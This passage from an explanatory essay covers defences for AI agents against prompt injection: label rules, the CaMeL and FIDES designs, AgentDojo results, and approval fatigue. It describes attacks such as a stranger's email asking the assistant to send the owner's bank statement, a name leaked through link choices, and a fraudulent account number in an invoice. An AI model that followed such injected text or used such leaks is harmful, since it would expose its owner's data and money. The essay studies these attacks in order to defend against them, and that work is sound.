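The harness can apply two rules to these labels before it runs a tool call. The first allows an action with consequences only if the call, including its arguments, is trusted. Under this rule alone, the owner could still share the bank statement with somebody new, but a stranger's text couldn't make the assistant share it. The second rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. If the harness applied only this rule, an injection could make the assistant send an email, but couldn't make it email the bank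 statement to the plumber.

Nobody can say precisely which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the harness has to give the output the combined label of everything the model read. Once an ordinary agent has read the plumber's email, its whole context and every call it makes afterward are untrusted, so it could do almost nothing in response to the email.

These rules also cover only direct flows of data, a guarantee called explicit secrecy. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data. Ayush Paul's site, where Claude spelled out a name by choosing links, exploited such a leak. Preventing every leak of this kind would require forbidding almost all publicly visible actions once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

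### CaMeL: planning before reading

The way out is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another, without tools, reads. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner writes a program, and an interpreter (ordinary software that carries out the program step by step) checks each tool call. If the owner types "Forward the plumber's latest invoice to Dana", a design of this kind works as follows:

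1. The planner receives the owner's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest message, picks out the invoice, looks up Dana's address and sends the invoice there.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the message in a variable, a named slot in memory, with an untrusted label. The planner never receives the content.
3. The program asks the reader, a second model, which attachment is the invoice. The reader has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer under the same untrusted label.
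4. The interpreter takes Dana's address from the owner's address book and labels it trusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks where each part of the call came from. The decision to send came from the owner's request and the address from the address book, so the call may go ahead with an untrusted attachment.

Suppose the plumber's email also contains a request for a bank statement. The planner wrote the program without reading that request, so no step fetches the statement. The reader may follow the request, but it can only return a misleading answer. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which lets a borrowed program use data but prevents the program from releasing it. The design also works for photographs, because the interpreter labels the picture untrusted whether it contains writing, optimised noise or only an invoice.

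The example also shows that the rules need careful design. The plumber sent the invoice only to the owner, so Dana isn't among its permitted readers, and a strict reader rule would block the email. But forwarding is meant to show a message to somebody new. The policy therefore needs an exception for new readers whom the owner chose. The interpreter can recognise these readers because no untrusted text influenced the choice.

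### FIDES: hiding only what needs hiding

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, does less planning in advance. Its planner runs in the usual agent loop and chooses each call after receiving the previous result. Before passing on a result, the harness checks the label of each field. If a field would make the context less trusted, the harness replaces it with a variable name. The planner might therefore receive an email's date but only a variable name in place of the body. It can pass that variable to another tool without the body entering its context.

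The planner can also query a separate model, which has no tools, about hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check the last three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar if there is one. The separate model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

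A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among three actions at most 1.6 bits, whereas a sentence can contain a whole prompt injection. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy may allow an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. If the question is whether to schedule a meeting, an attacker who controls the answer can cause an unwanted meeting but can't trigger a payment. This protection weakens if the planner may ask many questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million messages.

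### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, the injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its label checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked, with the plain average of the four settings in the last column:

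| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Developers of a real harness have to decide in advance which data a stranger might control. The researchers also reclassified some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, several of which had changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything private.

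Full protection with FIDES reduced the average completion rate from 84% to 50%, a much larger loss than the 6.3 points that Costa and colleagues highlight. The 6.3-point figure comes from tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with the checks off, so it measures only the loss from working with hidden data. That loss was about 24 points with GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or failed to query hidden text when needed. Today's models are much more capable than either, so this loss has probably shrunk further. The checks lowered GPT-4o's completion rate by about 11 more points, and a more capable model can't recover all of that because some tasks require actions that the policy forbids.

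The travel results show that hiding data can be a pure disadvantage. Many travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing private leaked, so the checks hardly affected the ordinary agent, while FIDES still had to work with variables. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Across all four settings, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

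Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes type-directed privilege separation, a related but stricter design. Agents without privileges read the dangerous text and convert it into data of a few approved types, with no free text, and privileged agents act only on that data. In benchmarks, this greatly reduced injections and eliminated some kinds. However, developers have to build it separately for each application, and agents sometimes fail at a task because the conversion removed something they needed.

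### When the plan depends on the mail

Some tasks require reading the data before choosing the right actions. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES has read such a file, its context is untrusted, so the check stops it from scheduling a payment, as designed, and the task fails.

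CaMeL's planner can't write a complete program for a task like "Deal with Daniel's email", because the request doesn't specify what Daniel wants. The owner could offer a menu of actions, such as replying, adding a meeting or doing nothing, and let the model that reads the email choose one. That works for routine mail but fails if Daniel asks for something that isn't on the menu.

Untrusted labels also spread through the assistant's memory, just as a poisoned entry's possible influence does, until the assistant can do little with most of what it has stored. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages mattered for an answer and generates the answer again from only those messages. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't read the other messages when generating it.

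A quicker remedy is to run a document through an injection detector and relabel it as trusted if the detector finds nothing. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn against relying on it too much. If an attacker's text got past the detector, it would be labelled as trusted, and the harness would correctly apply its rules to the wrong label.

### Wrong content in a permitted action

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent's choice of action better than they protect the action's content. If the owner asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, FIDES can make sure that it goes only to that colleague. But one of the emails could instruct the model reading it to return an empty summary, and the colleague would receive that. The policy could also require the content to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of strangers' mail.

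An invoice with a fraudster's account number is even harder to handle. If a rule says account numbers must come from a trusted source, the assistant could never pay a new plumber from an invoice. Without that rule, it would pay the fraudster, even though the planner never read the invoice. A new supplier has no earlier invoices to compare the number with, so a person has to check it.

### People who approve everything

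The owner usually decides what an agent may access. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that gives people a chance to consider whether access is needed before the system grants it. Approval requests have the same purpose, but they work only if people consider them. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Pirch and colleagues expect malicious skills to exploit users who grant too many permissions, as happens on mobile phones.

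Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, described earlier, suggests that this problem is serious. An approval step that people encounter dozens of times in a session provides little control, however well the harness enforces it.

Better labels can reduce the number of approval requests. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the ordinary agent completed about 42 fewer tasks in every 100 with the checks on, and FIDES about 11 fewer. If the harness asked the owner instead of blocking the call, FIDES might interrupt the owner about a quarter as often, though this is a rough estimate because one task can trigger several requests. By reducing requests, hiding data from the planner may also make the owner more likely to pay attention to those that remain.

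A request for approval should also identify the risk. The owner can judge "Pay £480 to an account this plumber hasn't used before?" but not "Allow the payment tool to run?" The harness should write the question from the arguments of the call. If the model wrote it after reading the invoice, the fraudster could supply a reassuring explanation for the new account through the invoice.
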